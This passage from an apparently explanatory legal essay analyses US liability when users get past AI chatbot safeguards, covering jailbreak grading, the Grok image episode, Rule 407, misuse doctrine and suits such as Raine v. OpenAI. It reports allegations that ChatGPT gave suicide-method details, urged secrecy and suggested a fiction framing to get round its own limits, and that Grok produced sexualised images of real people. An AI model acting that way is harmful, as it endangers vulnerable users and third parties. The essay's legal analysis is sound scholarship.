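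Jailbreaks can also be unreliable, since a chatbot may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. For attacks that hijack another user's AI agent, OpenAI requires researchers to show that the attack works at least half the time. The forum post calls this threshold far too high, because a terrorist group would need only one success.

Fixes for jailbreaks are usually partial. Anthropic reports that its first-generation classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86 to 4.4 percent. That is a big improvement, but a security team could not mark the problem as fixed, as it would after correcting a coding error.

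Fixing a jailbreak may also remove something useful, as a dispute over Claude Fable 5 showed in June 2026. Poireault reports that a jailbreak technique led the US government to impose export controls on the model, and that Anthropic responded with a new classifier to block the technique. *White House Demands Anthropic Stop All Jailbreaks. Experts Say No* (Park, 2026), which relays Wired's reporting, says White House officials had wanted Anthropic to make Fable impossible to jailbreak, which security experts considered technically impossible. Willison quoted a different objection, that the prompts were requests for help with defending software and that blocking them would make the model worse at fixing bugs. If that is right, a good product should have answered them.

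People can even disagree about whether a jailbreak happened. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that an AI hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 soon after its launch, and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. A company that decides which reports count as jailbreaks can influence how faulty its product looks.

The industry has started to grade jailbreaks instead of sorting them into fixed and unfixed. Quartz (2026) lists four measures that Anthropic was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners: how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how broad that gain is, how easily someone could turn the jailbreak into a weapon, and how easy it is to discover. Anthropic presented the measures as an early draft. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a similar scale. Ferreira (2026) compares it to CVSS, the standard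 scoring system for software flaws.

A shared scale would make it harder for a plaintiff to exaggerate a trivial jailbreak, or for a developer to dismiss a serious one as a content issue. But the companies designing it also sell the models, so a low score from a developer should count for less than one from an independent tester.

### Two official classifications

NIST's 2025 taxonomy sorts attacks on generative AI by whether the attacker wants to stop the system working, corrupt its output, extract private information or enable misuse. NIST also uses the first three goals for older, predictive AI. It adds the fourth for generative AI and classes jailbreaks under it. This is reasonable for engineers who need to know what they are defending against. But a list of attacks has no obvious place for a user who gets past a restriction by innocently rewording a request, and it does not address whether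 the developer's restrictions were strong enough.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts risks by how the harm arises. If a criminal uses a jailbreak to write malicious software, the harm falls under malicious use. The malfunctions category covers unreliable systems, such as those that give false information, and possible loss of human control over AI. The report covers weak safeguards mainly in a separate part on managing risks, so someone who read only the list of malfunctions could miss a safeguard that failed to do what its maker intended.

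Neither scheme was written to assign blame, so a developer's lawyer who cited both headings as expert agreement that jailbreaks are misuse would be reading too much into where the authors discussed them.

### Grok in January 2026

In early January 2026, users of the social network X were using Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images. Musk at first held users responsible, warning that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it.

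On 14 January, Musk, the head of xAI, wrote on X that Grok creates images only when users ask and refuses to produce anything illegal. He added that "adversarial hacking of Grok prompts" might sometimes do something unexpected, and that in such cases "we fix the bug immediately". He therefore described the same kind of event as both an attack by users and a bug for xAI to fix. He did not admit that any particular image came from a hack or a bug, and he denied knowing of any naked images of minors made by Grok.

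X announced the same day that it had introduced technical measures to stop the Grok account from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing. The restriction also covered paying subscribers. Many users had asked in plain words for a change of clothes, and the chatbot had complied. Those requests were not jailbreaks, and "hacking" describes them poorly. They suggest that Grok lacked a safeguard, which the company then added, rather than that users had got around one.

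Journalists also quoted an earlier post from the Grok account about "lapses in safeguards". The chatbot generates the account's replies, so this apology is weak evidence of what anyone at the company believed.

### What a repair proves in court

In US federal courts, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence often prevents a plaintiff from telling the jury that the developer fixed the jailbreak soon after the injury. If a measure taken afterwards would have made the injury less likely, the plaintiff cannot use it to prove negligence, a defect in a product or its design, or the need for a warning.

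The committee that drafted the rule reasoned that a repair is not really an admission, because people also make repairs after accidents that were nobody's fault. It also thought a company should not have to worry that making its product safer will make it lose a lawsuit.

Rule 407 protects only measures taken after the injury. Suppose a researcher reports a jailbreak in March, someone uses it to hurt a person in May, and the developer adds a filter in June. The rule bars using the June filter to prove a defect, but it does not bar the March report as evidence of what the developer knew. The timing can get complicated if the developer updates its service every few weeks. In a suit over a July injury, for example, the rule would not exclude the June filter, because the developer added it before the injury. Likewise, the rule would cover X's restrictions on Grok only in suits over injuries that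 happened before X imposed them.

A judge may also admit evidence of a later repair for another purpose, such as contradicting a witness or, if the defendant disputes it, showing that a precaution was feasible. A developer that argues no filter could have stopped the prompt therefore risks letting the jury hear about a later filter that did. It can avoid this by conceding that the filter was feasible. Judges could reasonably disagree about whether the broader claim that nobody can stop *every* jailbreak disputes the feasibility of a particular filter.

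Federal courts have generally applied the rule only to repairs by the defendant, so if an injured person sues only the deployer, the developer's later fix may be admissible. State courts have their own rules. The California Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that California's does not exclude later repairs in strict liability cases. This could matter to the Raine family, who sued OpenAI in a California state court.

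Rule 407 does not exclude evidence of a bounty that was already running when the injury happened. A dated email to Anthropic's jailbreak address would be much stronger evidence, because it would show what the company knew about a particular jailbreak. CERT/CC's notes also record when it notified each company. For example, it told OpenAI about the historical-period jailbreak on 16 December 2024, 45 days before publishing. According to the forum post, researchers in the private programmes must sign confidentiality agreements, but these do not normally stop a court from ordering a company to hand over their findings.

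If juries treated a bounty programme as an admission of fault, developers would have less reason to run one. Judges can reduce this risk by telling jurors to consider the programme only as evidence of knowledge or feasibility, or by excluding it if unfair prejudice would substantially outweigh its value as evidence. The developer can also use the programme to show that it took care. This argument is much more convincing if the developer acted on the reports it received, so the most useful evidence will often be how long it took to respond to a report of the weakness at issue, and what it did in the meantime.

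## When does US law treat a bypassed safeguard as the user's misuse?

In most American states, misuse defeats a product claim only if the maker could not reasonably have expected it. If the maker should have expected it, the user's conduct may still reduce the damages. A developer therefore cannot escape liability altogether just by showing that a user got around its safeguards.

### How the misuse defence works

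Lawyers use the word "misuse" for several arguments. A company may argue that its product was not defective, because a maker only has to design for uses it can reasonably expect. It may argue that the misuse, not the product, caused the injury. Or it may ask the jury to put part of the blame on the injured user, who can still receive some compensation. If the damages are $1 million, a user who was 30 percent at fault recovers $700,000. A user who was 60 percent at fault would recover $400,000 in California, but nothing in a state that bars claims by people who were mostly to blame.

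The states also differ on when misuse is a complete defence. California's standard jury instructions require misuse "so highly extraordinary" that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it, and it should therefore be considered the sole cause of the harm. Michigan's statute also protects makers from liability for unforeseeable misuse, but a judge decides what was foreseeable, and misuse includes using a product against the maker's instructions.

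Indiana normally divides fault by percentages, but its Supreme Court held in 2018 that unforeseeable misuse defeats the whole claim. The injured man had ignored several of the safety instructions for a power grinder. Arizona's statute also lets a manufacturer use a user's disregard of adequate instructions as a defense, but the state's Supreme Court held in 1995 that such misuse reduces the damages without barring the claim. The same jailbreak could therefore defeat a claim in Indiana but only reduce the damages in Arizona.

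A developer would struggle to meet California's version of the test by arguing that jailbreaks in general are highly extraordinary, because it pays people to find them. It would do better to argue that nobody could have expected the particular kind of harm.

### Machines with the guard removed

The closest older cases are probably those about factory machines. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a plastic-moulding machine had a safety gate that kept the operator's hands away from the moulds. The employer cut a hole in the gate so it could mould beads onto a continuous cord, and a worker's hand went through the hole and was crushed. There was evidence that the manufacturer knew about such changes.

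New York's highest court still ruled for the manufacturer. The machine was safe when sold, and the manufacturer was not responsible for somebody else destroying a key safety feature, "however foreseeable that modification may have been". The judges thought it unreasonable to expect a manufacturer to keep track of its machines in every customer's factory.

This rule is strict, but New York makes an exception for products deliberately built to work without the safety feature, such as a forklift with a removable overhead guard. New Jersey's Supreme Court was more generous to injured workers in *Soler v. Castmaster* (1984), allowing a claim if the manufacturer could have foreseen the alteration and designed against it.

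New York's highest court limited the effect of *Robinson* in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998). A 17-year-old grocery worker lost his hand in a meat grinder whose guard the store had removed. Hobart, the manufacturer, knew that many customers removed the guards, and began putting warnings on its grinders the year after it made this one. The court held that a manufacturer could be liable for failing to warn about a foreseeable alteration even if *Robinson* ruled out a design claim, partly because a warning costs much less than a tamper-proof machine.

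A federal appeals court later upheld a verdict against Hobart. The jury had assigned 5 percent of the companies' share of the blame to Hobart and 95 percent to the store, and a second jury found the worker one-third responsible for the accident. The appeals court reasoned that even if everyone knows meat grinders are dangerous, the worker could have learned from a warning that guards existed and that he should not use the machine without one.

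A developer would like to compare a jailbreak to the hole in the gate. In both cases the maker supplied a safeguard, and somebody defeated it on purpose. But the comparison has serious weaknesses:

- The employer in *Robinson* physically changed the machine. A jailbreak prompt leaves the model as it was, and typing prompts is the normal way to use it.
- A manufacturer loses control of a machine when it sells it. A developer that runs its model as an online service can watch for jailbreaks, suspend accounts and add new filters, as Ramakrishnan points out.
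- The injured workers had not removed the guards. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot and then sues over the answer is suing over a risk they helped to create, which makes their claim weaker than the workers' claims in this respect.

*Robinson* fits much better if a developer publishes a model's weights and a user retrains the model until it stops refusing, because the user has altered the product after it left the developer's control. But the developer chose to publish the weights knowing it could not recall them, and a court outside New York might consider that choice more important.

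*Liriano* suggests a modest duty to warn. A warning would not stop someone who wants the harmful answer, but it could help a parent or a school decide whether to let a child use a chatbot, especially if the developer knows that the safeguards weaken under some conditions.

### Children playing with lighters

Children who start fires with cigarette lighters are misusing them, but this misuse is well known. Before 1994, federal law did not require disposable lighters to be child-resistant, and injured families sued the makers for leaving out a safer mechanism.

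In *Phillips v. Cricket Lighters* (2003), a two-year-old took a lighter from his mother's purse and started a fire that killed him, his mother and another child. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court rejected the strict liability claim about the lighter's design because a toddler was not an intended user. It allowed the negligence claim to continue because a careful maker might have foreseen the accident and prevented it. Ohio's Supreme Court had already held, in *Perkins v. Wilkinson Sword* (1998), that a lighter's design could be defective because it lacked child-resistant features. Federal appeals courts applying Illinois and Michigan law had reached the opposite conclusion in 1994, largely because the danger of a lighter is obvious.

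So even when misuse is entirely foreseeable, the result can depend on the legal theory and the state. A teenager who rephrases a question to a chatbot is somewhat like the child with the lighter, because the maker can expect teenagers to use the product and test its limits. But a teenager understands more than a two-year-old. Courts usually compare a child's conduct with that of a reasonable child of the same age and experience, so a 16-year-old could still bear some of the fault.

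The comparison to child-resistant lighters fails for an adult who jailbreaks a model to hurt somebody. That person is more like an arsonist. Child-resistant lighters are not meant to stop arsonists, but filters against weapons instructions are meant to stop people with bad intentions.

The federal standard for lighters, which took effect in 1994, requires them to resist at least 85 percent of young children in a test, so a lighter can pass even if some children manage to light it. A similar standard for chatbots could require resistance to a set of known jailbreaks without requiring the impossible, but it would have to change often because users share new jailbreaks online.

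### When the jailbreak hurts somebody else

If a user's crime hurts a stranger, the developer cannot point to any misconduct by the victim. It can still argue that it owed the stranger no duty of care and that the crime broke the chain of causation.

Judges have often protected ordinary commerce by finding that a business owed no duty. Ramakrishnan quotes the Restatement's example of car dealers, who have no duty to check that their customers hold driving licences, even though some customers will obviously drive badly. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), a case about careless marketing, New York's highest court held that gun makers owed no duty to people shot with illegally obtained handguns.

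Courts can treat information differently. In *Remsburg v. Docusearch* (2003), a man bought a young woman's workplace address from an internet investigator, went there and killed her. New Hampshire's Supreme Court held that an investigator who sells someone's personal information must take reasonable care not to put that person at risk, because stalking is a foreseeable result.

Older cases often said that a deliberate crime breaks the chain of causation, but section 449 of the second Restatement of Torts states a large exception. A careless defendant is still liable if the risk of that crime was one of the reasons the defendant's conduct was careless. For example, a locksmith who hands a house key to a stranger can share liability for the burglary that follows.

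In *Stahlecker v. Ford* (2003), by contrast, a tyre failed and left a young woman stranded at night, and a man abducted and murdered her. Nebraska's Supreme Court held that the crime broke the causal chain between the allegedly defective tyre and her death. Tyres have to be sound to prevent crashes, not usually to protect stranded drivers from murderers.

A jailbreak that produces instructions for a planned attack is closer to the investigator's sale than to the failed tyre. The developer trains the model to refuse such requests because somebody might use the answers to commit a crime, so that crime is foreseeable. The argument is weaker if the answer was ordinary information, such as a shop's closing time, which a robber could probably have read on the shop's door.

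Even if the claim succeeds, the jury may have to divide the blame between the company and the criminal. Florida's Supreme Court refused to allow this in a 1997 case about a shooting in a store's car park, reasoning that a company should not reduce its liability by pointing to the crime it had a duty to guard against. The state's legislature changed the rule for property owners in 2023. Where juries do divide the blame, they will often assign most of it to a murderer who cannot pay.

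One event can also produce both kinds of claim. In December 2025, the estate of a man who killed his mother and then himself sued OpenAI in federal court, alleging that ChatGPT had driven him to do it, while his mother's estate sued separately in California state court. According to Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* (2025), a judge held in a procedural ruling in April 2026 that the state case did not prevent the federal one from continuing. OpenAI can raise the man's own conduct against his estate, but his mother had no part in what he typed.

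### Raine v. OpenAI

The most prominent test of the misuse defence is the suit over the death of Adam Raine. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. In their complaint, *Matthew Raine and Maria Raine v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), they say that he began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024, came to treat it as his closest confidant, and by December had told it about suicidal thoughts. They allege that, over the following months, ChatGPT gave him detailed information about methods, sometimes with a brief mention of crisis services, and urged him to keep his plans from his family.

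The parents claim, under both strict liability and negligence, that the design was defective and the warnings were inadequate. They also sue for wrongful death and unfair business practices. They call the death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices", and point to features such as ChatGPT's memory of personal details and its tendency to agree with users. As Ramakrishnan notes, they also allege that OpenAI cut months of planned safety evaluation to one week so it could launch the model a day before Google's. In October 2025, they amended the complaint to accuse OpenAI of deliberately relaxing its rules on conversations about self-harm.

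The parents also allege that ChatGPT told their son it could discuss the subject if he was asking for a piece of writing, and that he then gave that reason to get answers. If that is right, OpenAI will struggle to call the workaround unforeseeable, because its own product suggested it. It would also be harder to put much blame on a 16-year-old for following the suggestion.

OpenAI answered the complaint in November 2025, denying that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. It said that he had shown serious risk factors for several years before he used ChatGPT. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports that the company also relied on messages in which he said he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted. These arguments concern causation and could succeed even if the safeguards were poor. American courts have traditionally hesitated to hold anyone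 liable for another person's suicide, with exceptions for defendants such as hospitals that have taken charge of a patient. In 1988, California's Supreme Court held that pastors who counselled a suicidal young man had no legal duty to prevent his death.

OpenAI's other main argument was misuse. It listed several kinds, but in California only "unforeseeable use" could defeat the claim. The others would mostly help reduce the damages. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Raine had used ChatGPT in the way it was programmed to act.

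OpenAI cites more than 100 referrals to help. These are good evidence that it had built a safeguard that often worked, but they are also evidence that the system detected a risk each time and let the conversation continue. A jury would probably want to know what ChatGPT wrote immediately after each referral, and whether a stronger response was available, such as ending the discussion or alerting a parent.

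When the suit was filed, OpenAI also said publicly that some of its safeguards might not work in longer conversations and that it was trying to fix this (Los Angeles Times, 2025). If the company knew this before April 2025, it will be harder to argue that the failure was the user's doing. If it learned of the problem only by studying this case, the statement would be much weaker evidence.

Ramakrishnan gives a hypothetical case close to the misuse argument, in which a lawyer truthfully tells a chatbot that he is researching liability for AI, discusses hypothetical questions about suicide, and uses some of the information to kill himself. Ramakrishnan doubts that any court would hold the developer strictly liable, but thinks the family should have some chance of redress if the developer had not installed readily available monitoring that would have detected strong signs of distress. On that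 view, a user's stated reason for asking matters less than the other signs the developer could have noticed.

There is no reported ruling on OpenAI's misuse defence, and the case does not appear to have reached a verdict, so the parents' account and OpenAI's both remain allegations.

### Can the terms of use settle the matter?

PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* reports that OpenAI's terms forbid using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. The terms also forbid bypassing its safeguards, which OpenAI says Raine did, according to *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*. The company adds that Raine was under 18 and needed a parent's permission to use the service.

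Breaking these rules may give OpenAI good grounds to close an account, but a company that bans a specific use has shown that it expected some people to try it. The ban alone does not protect the company from every claim. In states such as Michigan and Arizona, ignoring an instruction can count towards misuse, but courts there would still have to decide whether terms that few people read are equivalent to a clear warning on a product.

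Terms of use may also try to limit what the company has to pay. American courts generally do not let the maker of a new product use such a clause to escape liability for injuring a consumer. They are more willing to enforce waivers of negligence claims, such as those signed by people who take part in dangerous sports. Whether the clause holds can therefore depend on whether a court treats a chatbot as a product or a service.

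A contract with a minor is even weaker, because California allows people to cancel most contracts they made before turning 18. If they die before doing so, their heirs or personal representative may cancel for them. The Raine family could therefore challenge any clause that limits OpenAI's liability. Even if they cancelled the contract, OpenAI could still use the warnings as evidence that Raine knew about the danger.

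The terms of service that a user accepts do not bind people who never agreed to them, such as the family of someone the user murdered. The terms may help the developer show that it tried to discourage crime, but a ban on criminal use that it hardly enforced would be poor evidence of care.

### The Florida State University shooting

On 17 April 2025, a gunman killed two people and wounded several others at Florida State University. Phoenix Ikner, a student there, is accused of the shooting and has pleaded not guilty. Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba died in the attack, sued OpenAI and Ikner in federal court in May 2026. She alleges that Ikner used ChatGPT for months before the attack and discussed mass shootings with it (Agraz, 2026, *OpenAI Sued Over Alleged Role of ChatGPT in Deadly Florida State University*).

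One question in the complaint was about the busiest times at the student union, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. Thousands of students might ask the same thing to find a quiet time for lunch. Joshi argues that OpenAI should have connected such questions with the rest of the conversation and built a way to alert someone that the police might need to investigate. She also says the failure was a "substantial factor" in the harm, CyberScoop reports.

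If Ikner asked in plain words, OpenAI cannot argue that he bypassed its safeguards, though it can still argue that each answer was harmless. It could not make that second argument about instructions for a weapon.

OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss one of the suits over the shooting. According to Law360, it argues that it could not have known of the gunman's plans and that it had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack. The first argument is much less convincing if the chat records contain clear signs of a plan than if they contain scattered questions about guns, news and campus life.

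The argument about duty has some support in cases about therapists. In 1976, California's Supreme Court held in *Tarasoff* that a therapist may have to protect someone a patient threatens to hurt, but in 1991 a Florida appeals court declined to impose a similar duty to warn. A chatbot company has a weaker relationship with its users than a therapist has with a patient, though it keeps a more complete record of what they say.

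OpenAI has also raised a free speech defense. In Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, a woman whose husband was killed responds that the First Amendment does not protect the company. In *Rice v. Paladin* (1997), a federal appeals court allowed families to sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. But that publisher had conceded, for the sake of argument, that it intended to help criminals. A developer that trained its model to refuse such requests would not concede that.

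No ruling on OpenAI's request to dismiss has been reported. More people have since sued, including Reese Gourley, who survived the shooting, according to Cross (2026), in *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*. The state of Florida is also suing OpenAI, under consumer-protection law. Dickerson (2026), in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, reports that a federal judge returned that case to state court in September 2026, without ruling on misuse.

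### Should developers pay for all misuse?

Ramakrishnan argues against holding developers strictly liable whenever somebody uses a model to cause harm, though such a rule could let courts avoid many of these arguments. Suppose a chatbot teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet, or a model makes it easier to send large numbers of emails and a criminal uses it to spread malicious software. It seems wrong to make the developer pay merely because its model was useful, and Ramakrishnan thinks virtually all courts would refuse.

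The main reason is that a developer does not collect all the benefits of its product. Imagine that a model's answers about medicine doses bring the public $10 million of benefit a year, of which the developer earns $1 million, and that misuse of the answers causes $2 million of harm. (The example is Ramakrishnan's, but the figures are invented.) The public is better off with the answers, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $1 million a year, so it would train the model to refuse. Under negligence, the developer would pay only if giving the answers, or giving them without some precaution, was unreasonable.

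Liability for misuse of a general-purpose model is also hard to insure. A company that makes software for reading X-rays can list most of the ways people might misuse it, but a general-purpose model can help with almost anything, so the risk is hard to price. Ramakrishnan compares this with cases in which courts refused to hold the makers of non-defective components liable for other companies' defective products, partly because nobody could insure against every possible use.

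Gabriel Weil, another law professor, defends strict liability. In a negligence case, the injured person usually has to identify a precaution that the developer should have taken, which is hard when few people outside the company understand the technology. Under strict liability, the developer must pay whether or not it was negligent, so it has a reason to look for precautions that no court would think of and to consider whether to release the model at all. To address the lost benefits, Weil proposed in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that the government subsidise useful forms of AI development directly.

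Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not fix the problem. Even a heavily subsidised developer would save money by refusing to write code that most people would use innocently and a few would use in an attack. The government would have to subsidise particular answers in particular circumstances, which would take great expertise. The argument seems right for everyday abilities but is less persuasive for designing dangerous viruses, where the public loses little if a developer is too cautious.

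Weil's proposal can be limited to such abnormally dangerous abilities. Ramakrishnan objects that courts have generally applied this kind of liability to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them, and that it would be hard to decide which abilities qualify. Finding weaknesses in software, for example, helps both attackers and defenders. Legislatures could extend the liability to sellers and list the abilities it covers, though they would need to update the list regularly.

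Very large disasters are a problem for both sides because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer that has $5 billion and could cause $200 billion of damage, and lists the cost of three levels of safeguards. The last two columns below follow from those figures, assuming the developer always has to pay and loses everything if the disaster happens.

| Safeguards | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected loss to the developer | Total cost to the developer |
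|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million | $205 million |

Under strict liability, the developer would choose the basic safeguards. Under negligence, it would choose the advanced safeguards if courts excused any developer that had them, because its total cost would then be only $50 million. That supports Ramakrishnan's claim that negligence can work better when bankruptcy is possible.

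But neither rule would persuade the developer to buy the comprehensive safeguards, which cost $200 million, because it can expect to lose only $100 million with no safeguards. They would still be worth it for the public, since upgrading from basic safeguards costs $190 million and cuts the expected damage from $2 billion to $200 million. Weil would require insurance and award punitive damages in smaller cases where the same conduct risked a catastrophe, so that the developer pays for some of the larger risk in advance. Ramakrishnan wants regulation before release.

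Ramakrishnan does not think developers should be free of liability for misuse, and calls it indefensible to hold only the builders of specific applications liable, as some in the industry propose. Judges could instead dismiss weak negligence claims early and let stronger ones reach a jury. For jailbreaks, this would mean asking what the developer could reasonably have done about the weakness, which is fairer than asking whether the user misbehaved, though harder to answer.

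### Proposals in Congress

Congress could replace some of these state rules. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue their developers. The bill would restrict contract terms that limit liability, and it would presume that a danger is not obvious to users under 18. Both provisions would help families like the Raines. The bill would also hold a deployer liable as a developer if the deployer intentionally misused a system and caused harm. This would help a developer whose business customer had switched off the safeguards.

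In autumn 2026, senators from both parties called for makers and users to be liable for misuse, arguing that this would give companies more reason to prevent cyberattacks by rogue AI agents, Law360 reports. But when an agent attacks a system without being asked, no user has misused it. A law written for that problem might do little to settle who pays when a person deliberately jailbreaks a model. It would need to specify whether the maker is liable for every successful jailbreak or only for those it could reasonably have prevented.

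## When does US law treat a bypassed safeguard as a defect or malfunction?

Even if a developer loses the argument about misuse, the injured person still has to prove that the product was defective or that the developer was careless. Strict product liability can make this easier, because the injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness. But it applies only to products, and chatbot companies say they provide a service.

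### Product or service?

*Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the suit over the suicide of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer, led to the first major ruling on this question for a chatbot. According to Mondaq, his mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that the Character.AI app was flawed in design because the company programmed its characters to behave like humans, did not confirm users' ages, gave users no way to exclude indecent content, and left out reporting mechanisms. The company replied that product liability law does not cover services or intangible ideas.

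Judge Anne Conway took a middle course in May 2025. Courts don't usually treat ideas or words as products. *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026) describes one case she discussed, in which a mother alleged that the video game *Mortal Kombat* had inspired a player to stab her son. The court rejected the mother's product claim because the harm came from the game's expressive content. But a Florida court had treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as a product in a suit about a flaw in the app itself.

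Judge Conway held that Character.AI was a product insofar as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app" (Law360, *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). She reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. The company had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech, so she declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

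The case ended without a trial or an appeal. Judge Conway refused to let the company appeal early, and on 7 January 2026 the parties announced a settlement whose terms are mostly undisclosed. Ramakrishnan notes that the companies settled four related suits at the same time. Other judges may find the ruling persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

A jailbroken answer is hard to place on either side of Judge Conway's line. If a user obtains instructions for making a poison, those instructions are information, and in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) a federal appeals court refused to treat a guide to wild mushrooms as a product, even though two readers who relied on it had needed liver transplants. But the court accepted that aeronautical charts could be products, and suggested that software might be one too if it failed to produce the result it was designed for. A filter that lets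 through what it was built to block seems to fail in that way.

The developer would reply that a filter handles only ideas, so a complaint about the filter is a complaint about ideas. Judge Conway's reasoning favours the injured person here. Taken literally, though, it leaves little of her own limit on claims about ideas, because every harmful answer depends on how somebody designed the system. Claims about features such as age checks, or a rule that ends a conversation after repeated warnings, are probably safer than claims about the wording of an answer.

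Other courts have also disagreed about whether software is a product. A Missouri appeals court held in 2025 that Lyft's app is one. In California, a state judge found in 2023 that Facebook was more like a service, while a federal judge there examined social media platforms feature by feature. Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), in *USA Trends and Developments*, think courts are moving towards the feature-by-feature approach, in which they ask whether a particular feature works like a safety mechanism or some other part of an ordinary product. They add that a company may eventually win on the law and still face expensive demands for its internal test results long before trial.

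### The coordinated ChatGPT cases

The next important ruling may come from California. In February 2026, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI, including the Raine case, as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431). OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raine family opposed it. The order paused any challenge to the complaints until a judge took charge of the coordinated cases.

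The name of the proceedings doesn't settle whether ChatGPT is a product, and no court appears to have decided the question by early December 2026. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software-based service" in its filings, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over the university shooting, partly on the ground that ChatGPT is not a product. Vandana Joshi points out in a complaint in one of the shooting suits that OpenAI itself has described ChatGPT as a product.

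A decision in the California cases might have little bearing on jailbreaks. The plaintiffs who asked for coordination mostly complain about ChatGPT's memory, its flattery and its human-like manner, which they say made users dependent or fed their delusions. A judge could call those features parts of a product without deciding how well a safeguard must resist someone trying to get around it.

An injured person can also win a negligence claim without relying on product law. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* reports that in March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent over features that harmed young users. Negligence also covers some cases that product law does not. Ramakrishnan points out that product liability requires a sale or other commercial distribution, so it would not apply if someone stole a model from a developer's computers, and almost certainly would not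 apply if the developer had published the model's weights without a commercial motive.

### Manufacturing defects

Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a product has a manufacturing defect if it "departs from its intended design". The usual example is a cracked glass bottle in an otherwise sound batch.

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents describing how their models should behave. If these documents are the intended design, one could argue that a model that violates them after a jailbreak prompt has a manufacturing defect, because it has departed from that design. Ramakrishnan thinks this argument would probably fail, because courts generally understand manufacturing defects as flaws in the construction of a particular item, whereas every copy of a model has the same weakness.

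That objection isn't quite conclusive. If a factory misread its blueprint and used the wrong steel in every ladder, the ladders would be identical but would all depart from the design. California's definition also helps the injured person because it covers a product that differs from the maker's design or specifications *or* from other typical units.

A behaviour document is hard to treat as a blueprint because it describes what the developer hopes training will achieve, whereas a blueprint specifies what to build, and an inspector can compare the finished ladder with it. If falling short of the developer's hopes counted as a manufacturing defect, nearly every bad design would be one, because hardly any company intends its product to hurt people. The weights that the developer tested and chose to release are a better candidate for the design.

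The argument is much stronger when one copy of the system differs from the others. If an engineer forgot to switch on a filter for some of the company's servers, users who reached those servers would get a product that the developer did not intend to supply. A chatbot that answers a prompt once and refuses it the next time does not depart from the intended product in this way, because developers deliberately build some randomness into how a model chooses its words.

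### Design defects: what consumers expect

Most jailbreak claims will therefore have to be about design. Courts use two main tests, and some states, including California, use both.

Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product fails to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), California's Supreme Court limited this test to cases where people's everyday experience tells them how safe a product should be. Drivers know that a car should not explode while waiting at a traffic light, but they don't know how a wheel should behave in a complicated collision, so a jury in a collision case like that needs expert testimony and the risk-benefit test.

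An ordinary person might well expect a chatbot not to encourage a child to commit suicide, even if the child gives a false reason for asking. Few people have any expectation about how a chatbot should respond to a harmful question written in an unusual code. Between these cases, expectations may depend on the company's advertising. For example, parents have reason to expect more of a chatbot if its developer tells them it is safe for teenagers.

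The test is awkward when the user is the attacker, because the attacker wants the safeguard to fail. But the injured person may be a stranger. California has let bystanders sue over defective products since 1969, partly because they have no chance to inspect a product or choose a safer one. But a bystander has not used the chatbot and may struggle to name a specific expectation that it violated.

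### Design defects: what a safer design would cost

The risk-utility test compares the danger of a design with its benefits. Under the Restatement, the injured person must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and that leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. California's rule is more favorable to the injured person, because once they prove that the design caused the harm, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

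The test can come down to arithmetic, as in this invented example. A chatbot's jailbroken answers cause an expected $10 million of harm a year. A new filter would cost $2 million a year, made up of $1.2 million for computers and staff and $800,000 for the useful answers it would wrongly refuse. If H₀ is the expected harm without the filter, H₁ the expected harm with it, and C its full cost, the filter is justified if

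H₀ − H₁ > C

Suppose a safeguard costs $2 million and the expected harm without it is $10 million. If the safeguard cuts the expected harm to $4 million, it prevents $6 million of harm, and leaving it out looks like a defect. If it cuts the expected harm only to $9 million, it prevents $1 million, so the developer could reasonably do without it. The safeguard breaks even if it cuts the expected harm to $8 million.

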